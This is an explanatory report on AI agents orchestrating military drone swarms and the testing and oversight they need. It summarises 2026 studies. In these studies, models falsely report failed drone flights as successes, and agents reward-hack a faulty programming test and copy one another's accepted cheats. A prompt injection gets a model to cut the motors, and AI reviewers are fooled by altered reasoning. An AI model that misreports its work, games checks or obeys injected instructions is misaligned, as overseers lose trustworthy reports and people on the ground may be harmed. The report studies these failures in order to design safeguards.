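The announcement says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The project's official remit is broader, since the Department of War's AI strategy (2026) and its list of AI projects both include the "kill chain execution" that Hegseth wanted from agents. The two descriptions are compatible if agents help carry out strikes that a person has ordered.

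Agents that do the orchestrating make decisions that used to belong to a commander's staff. If they find 200 possible targets and show the commander three, software has rejected the other 197. Richard and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses its own sources gains decision rights, because its choice determines what the commander can take into account. A commander could partly check the agents' selection by occasionally asking for a random sample of the rejected options.

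The Pentagon has promised rigorous testing and oversight of Agent Network. But a defence intelligence security official outside the project said tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and governing them all will be nearly impossible, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). Many defence offices are starting to use agents, and some let staff build their own. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" a whole network protection team made up of agents.

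### Language models in command of drones

Two experiments from 2026 show what can go wrong when a language model gives drones their orders. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) described missions in ordinary language and let a model direct ten simulated drones from take-off to landing, with no person involved. They ran six models on four missions, ten times each. In two missions, one with a planning tool that worked out the drones' positions and one without, the drones had to cover a 400-by-300-metre rectangle with their cameras. In another, they had to form a star, and in the last, they had to collect readings from four sensors and decide whether to irrigate a field.

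| Model | Cover an area, with planning tool | Cover an area, without it | Form a star | Decide on irrigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 100% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Two lighter models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 8B, seldom completed any mission.

GPT-5.2 seems to have done far better without the planning tool, but the two missions had different criteria for passing. With the tool, every drone had to reach its position, land and switch off its motors. Without it, the mission passed if at least one drone took off and landed inside the rectangle and none collided. GPT-5.2 often got the drones to their positions but then failed to land them all or switch off their motors.

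The irrigation results matter more to a commander who relies on limits. The rule was to irrigate if average humidity was below 57 per cent or average temperature above 30 degrees. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek collected all the readings in nine runs out of ten but made the right decision in only four. GPT-5.2 irrigated too often and DeepSeek too rarely. A limit such as "attack nothing within 300 metres of a marked building" requires the same kind of comparison. Ordinary code should make that comparison instead of the model, because a few lines would get it right every time.

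Iannoli and colleagues added some safeguards. For example, if a model tried to finish while drones were still flying, the controlling software inserted a reminder into the model's instructions. The researchers report that such reminders made the missions more reliable, but a model can still fail to follow them. They wrote the reminders after watching earlier runs fail, so the reminders cover only the kinds of failure they had already seen. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

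In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) tested a larger set of models, each flying a single drone. They scored 1,037 flights, including 27 by real quadcopters in netted cages, using flight records instead of the models' reports. Eight of the eleven main models passed at least 90 per cent of the routine missions with one autopilot, and seven did with another.

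Those figures leave out timing. One mission included a hover of about ten seconds, and when Ramos Silva and Burke included its length in the scoring, only one model passed 90 per cent with the first autopilot and three with the second. The models have no clock and can only let time pass by making another call to the software, so only 26 of 110 hovers lasted between 8 and 12 seconds. The pass rates are also somewhat inflated, because Ramos Silva and Burke repeated some failed flights after fixing faults in their own software but did not replace any passes.

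Of the 124 flights that failed, the models reported 62 as successes. In 28 of these, the false report came from a misleading message sent by the drone software, most often "success" when it had accepted a command but the drone had not yet moved. Nothing in the software's messages supported the other 34 claims. One model reported its mission complete in a message that also gave the drone's position, 1,209 metres from the launch point. An agent's report that it has destroyed a launcher is therefore poor evidence, and the battalion's operator would need the drone's pictures and position data.

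### Safeguards outside the model

The same experiment provides good evidence for putting limits in software separate from the model. In 110 flights, Ramos Silva and Burke told a model to send the drone 50 km away, far outside its permitted zone. The model sent no such command in 48 flights, and separate software blocked the command in the other 62. When they tried the mission with an older program that had no such check, the drone left the zone in 9 of 30 flights.

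Another safeguard, which relied on the model, failed in some tests. Before cutting the motors, the software sent the model a warning and a one-time code to return as confirmation. Ramos Silva and Burke tested this safeguard with prompt injection, hiding an instruction to cut the motors in the text the model was reading. With its reasoning mode off, Grok 4.20 returned the code and cut the motors in all ten trials, though none of the simulated drones crashed because they were on the ground. With its reasoning mode on, it refused every time.

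This supports Oktenli's proposal to put checks outside the AI model. If the battalion's orchestrator asks for confirmation before an attack, the request should go to a person through a channel that the agent cannot read or write to. Likewise, a clock in the drone's own software should enforce the order to stop attacking at 10:00.

A simple script with no AI model flew the routine missions faster than the models and with exact timing. The models were useful when nobody had fixed the task in advance. In 37 of 51 flights, they found the nearest hospital on a map service, flew there and came back. A sensible division of work would let the agent interpret the order and propose a plan, while ordinary code handles timing, limits and the movement of the drones.

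### Eight assumptions behind military testing

An army also needs to test its agents before it relies on them. In August 2026 Richard and colleagues drew 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO. They found that the practices depend on eight assumptions, and that agents weaken all eight. The last column applies the assumptions to the 40-drone mission.

| Group | What testers assume | How an agent could break the assumption |
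|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and test a sample | The agent devises a manoeuvre that fits no class |
| Specifiability | They know what inputs the system will receive | The agent consults a source that nobody tested |
| Specifiability | The set of connected systems is fixed | A unit adds a new drone or another agent |
| Stability | Repeated trials sample one stable process | The same order produces very different plans, and small differences grow with each step |
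| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory grows while its version number stays the same |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | The agent starts to put destroying launchers ahead of protecting the bridge |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Two agents work well separately and badly together |
| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has the time and authority to step in | The agents act faster than the operator can follow |

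Richard and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot support a broad claim that a system of agents is reliable. They propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support, and use imaginary command scenarios to show where the difficulties are.

Specifiability is the ability to describe a system's behaviour well enough in advance to choose representative tests. In one scenario, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit to a new support area. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, which would leave the attack exposed an hour before it began. Testers who classed both proposals as "move a unit" might test only the harmless one. The narrower claims here are that an agent can be trusted in one stated role and setting, that testers can recognise an unsafe plan even when its result looks fine, and that software checks dangerous actions against formal rules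 before they happen. The software that kept Ramos Silva and Burke's drones inside their zone is a simple example of such a check.

Stability concerns whether test results still apply later. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that keeps a map of the ships around a naval force and passes it from one watch officer to the next. The map includes the agent's own inferences from earlier sightings, which the new officer cannot distinguish from the sightings themselves. The software version has not changed, so nobody orders new tests. Testers might still show that they can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation, trace its cause and judge whether it was justified. They might also show that they can send a correction to every part of the system that relies on the mistaken information.

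Composability is the degree to which tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave. In this scenario, three agents separately plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan is sound by itself, but the plans assume different positions and timetables. Staff officers used to notice such conflicts when they talked to one another, and the agent that merges the plans has replaced those conversations. The four remaining claims are that testers can:

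- measure how the whole departs from what its parts did alone
- observe the messages that pass between agents
- trace a failure to its origin
- detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group

These may be the hardest claims to support. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two models that each complied with harmful requests less than 3 per cent of the time. Together, the models produced unsafe results 43 per cent of the time.

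The scenario for supervisability is the task-reassigning system in which human approval becomes a rubber stamp. Richard and colleagues propose no supervisability claims, for two reasons. Supervision depends on the person and the system together, so evidence for it must come from experiments with people, which the testing documents they reviewed do not include. Supervision also depends on stability, because nobody can judge whether an operator trusts an agent too much without first measuring how well the agent performs.

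That is a fair reason to leave the question for later, but an army cannot learn from the review whether its promises of human oversight will hold. Richard and colleagues call this the largest gap. Their findings are also mostly inferred from how agents work rather than drawn from military trials, and classified programmes may have solved some of these problems.

### Agents that copy one another's cheating

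Some of the best evidence that a group of agents can behave differently from its individual members comes from programming. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy a test and to report any problem they could not solve.

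When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated.

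Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents helped more if they came early. In teams with one cheat not marked as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record showed a cheat as accepted, most agents cheated despite a warning.

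Vaid also built networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater. Over three rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent, but it reached only 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. None of the 3,055 agents in these networks cheated on the next problem, so the cheating did not always last. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat.

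The percentages do not carry over to military systems, because every task was a programming problem and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. But the conditions behind them could occur there. Suppose ten agents each direct four of the battalion's drones, and the software marks a launcher as destroyed when an agent submits a picture with smoke in it. If one agent submits a picture of a burning field and the software accepts it, the other nine can see in the shared record that this works. The battalion should test whether the others copy it by running the agents together, with one another's accepted work in view. It should also have a second drone look before the software marks a launcher as destroyed. If the agents exchanged only positions and battery levels, they would have much less to copy.

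### One agent for strikes and one for supply

Agents can also cause harm together even when each follows its rules. Suppose the battalion puts one agent in charge of attacks and another in charge of batteries. The strike agent is allowed to attack any object that the recognition software labels as a launcher with at least 60 per cent confidence, within the commander's other limits. The supply agent is allowed to postpone battery changes when stocks are low. Both agents have passed their tests, but they were tested separately.

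A one-way attack drone is circling an object labelled "launcher, 60 per cent". Destroying a launcher is worth 10 points, and the drone has a 0.5 chance of destroying one it attacks, so attacking now has an expected score of 10 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3 points. The strike agent compares this with the value of keeping the drone searching, which it estimates at 0.1 points per minute of flying time. The drone has 40 more minutes if a new battery is on the way and 20 if not.

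| | Battery change goes ahead | Supply agent postpones it |
|---|---|---|
| Score for attacking now | 3 | 3 |
| Value of keeping the drone | 40 × 0.1 = 4 | 20 × 0.1 = 2 |
| What the strike agent does | Keeps watching | Attacks |

If the drone keeps watching, a better view may show that the object is a lorry, but when batteries run short, the drone attacks before anyone finds out. If the 60 per cent estimate is accurate, two in five such attacks will hit something other than a launcher.

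The commander set the limits on attacks, and a supply officer agreed that battery changes could wait, but neither decided that a battery shortage should lead the swarm to attack less certain targets. The records would show that both agents stayed within their limits. The shortage would even seem to ease, because a drone that has destroyed itself in an attack no longer needs a battery. An operator who had to approve each attack would see the usual label and no sign that the shortage had prompted the request.

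Fixed software could also let battery stocks influence attacks, but an engineer could find that connection by reading both sets of rules. An agent might weigh batteries against attacks without anyone having written a formula for it. Testers would have to run both agents together and change one thing at a time, for example by halving the stock of batteries and checking whether attacks increase.

Raising the minimum confidence to 90 per cent would solve the problem in this example. Any permitted attack would then score at least 4.5 points, which is more than the value of keeping the drone in either case, so the battery decision would no longer matter. Whoever chose 60 per cent may have assumed that the drones would usually wait for a better view. A commander should set each limit at a level that would be acceptable even if the software always operated exactly at that limit.

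### What people still decide

People still make important decisions when agents do the orchestrating, but most of these come before the mission or apply to the whole swarm. Each one needs something in place to have any effect:

| Decision | Example | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Protect the bridge until the brigade has crossed | The agent restates the goal before launch, and someone checks it |
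| Weights | How much a launcher matters compared with a radar | A named owner, an expiry date, and tests of what happens when the weight changes |
| Permissions | Which data, tools and other agents an agent may use | Separate software that enforces the list, which the agent cannot extend |
| Limits | No attack within 300 metres of a marked building | Ordinary code outside the model, and an accurate map |
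| When to stop | End all attacks once the brigade is across | A stop command that bypasses the agent, and a safe default for drones that cannot receive it |
| When test evidence expires | Test again after six months or any change of model | A record of normal behaviour, and an officer who can ground the system |

The stop command needs particular care. In Ramos Silva and Burke's system, a model needed at least two turns to cut the motors in an emergency. A turn typically took 0.6 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the model, and had no upper limit. Ramos Silva and Burke relied instead on a person with a radio switch that acted directly on the drone's autopilot. A jammer could block such a switch, so the battalion would still need its lost-link rule.

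Test evidence is harder to manage because an agent can change while its software stays the same. Richard and colleagues describe one method, which is to keep a frozen copy of the system that testers approved and regularly give the same inputs to the copy and the system in use. Suppose two runs of the frozen copy disagree on 4 of 200 recorded sightings through ordinary variation. If the system in use later disagrees with the copy on 20 of the 200, something has probably changed, and the officer should suspend it until testers know why. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much change should trigger new tests. An army would have to choose a threshold and revise it with experience.

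### Using AI to watch the agents

AI can also help people oversee agents, mainly because it can read far more than they can. If the battalion's mission produced 10,000 recorded steps, a person spending ten seconds on each would need almost 28 hours. An AI reviewer could select 100 steps for a person to examine properly. Vaid's reviewer caught nearly every cheat, and Richard and colleagues cite a study in which AI reviewers that gathered their own evidence came close to human reviewers on software tasks. Ramos Silva and Burke also fixed faults that an automated review found in their safety software.

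But AI reviewers can be fooled. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the reviewers' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Other reviewers changed their verdicts when researchers reworded the instructions without changing the meaning. Richard and colleagues therefore consider AI reviewers better suited to exploring results and sorting cases than to certifying a system. Vaid's results also suggest that a reviewer that rejects a bad action but leaves it in the shared record may not stop other agents from copying it.

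The person also sees only what the reviewer selects. If 20 of the 10,000 steps are dangerous and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of them, the person never sees the other four. If the person also read 100 of the remaining steps at random, there would be only about a 4 per cent chance that the sample included any of those four. Planted errors would be a better test of the reviewer, whether AI or human. The battalion should also use a different model for review from the one that directs the drones, to reduce the risk of shared faults, and have it judge flight records and pictures before it reads the agent's explanation.
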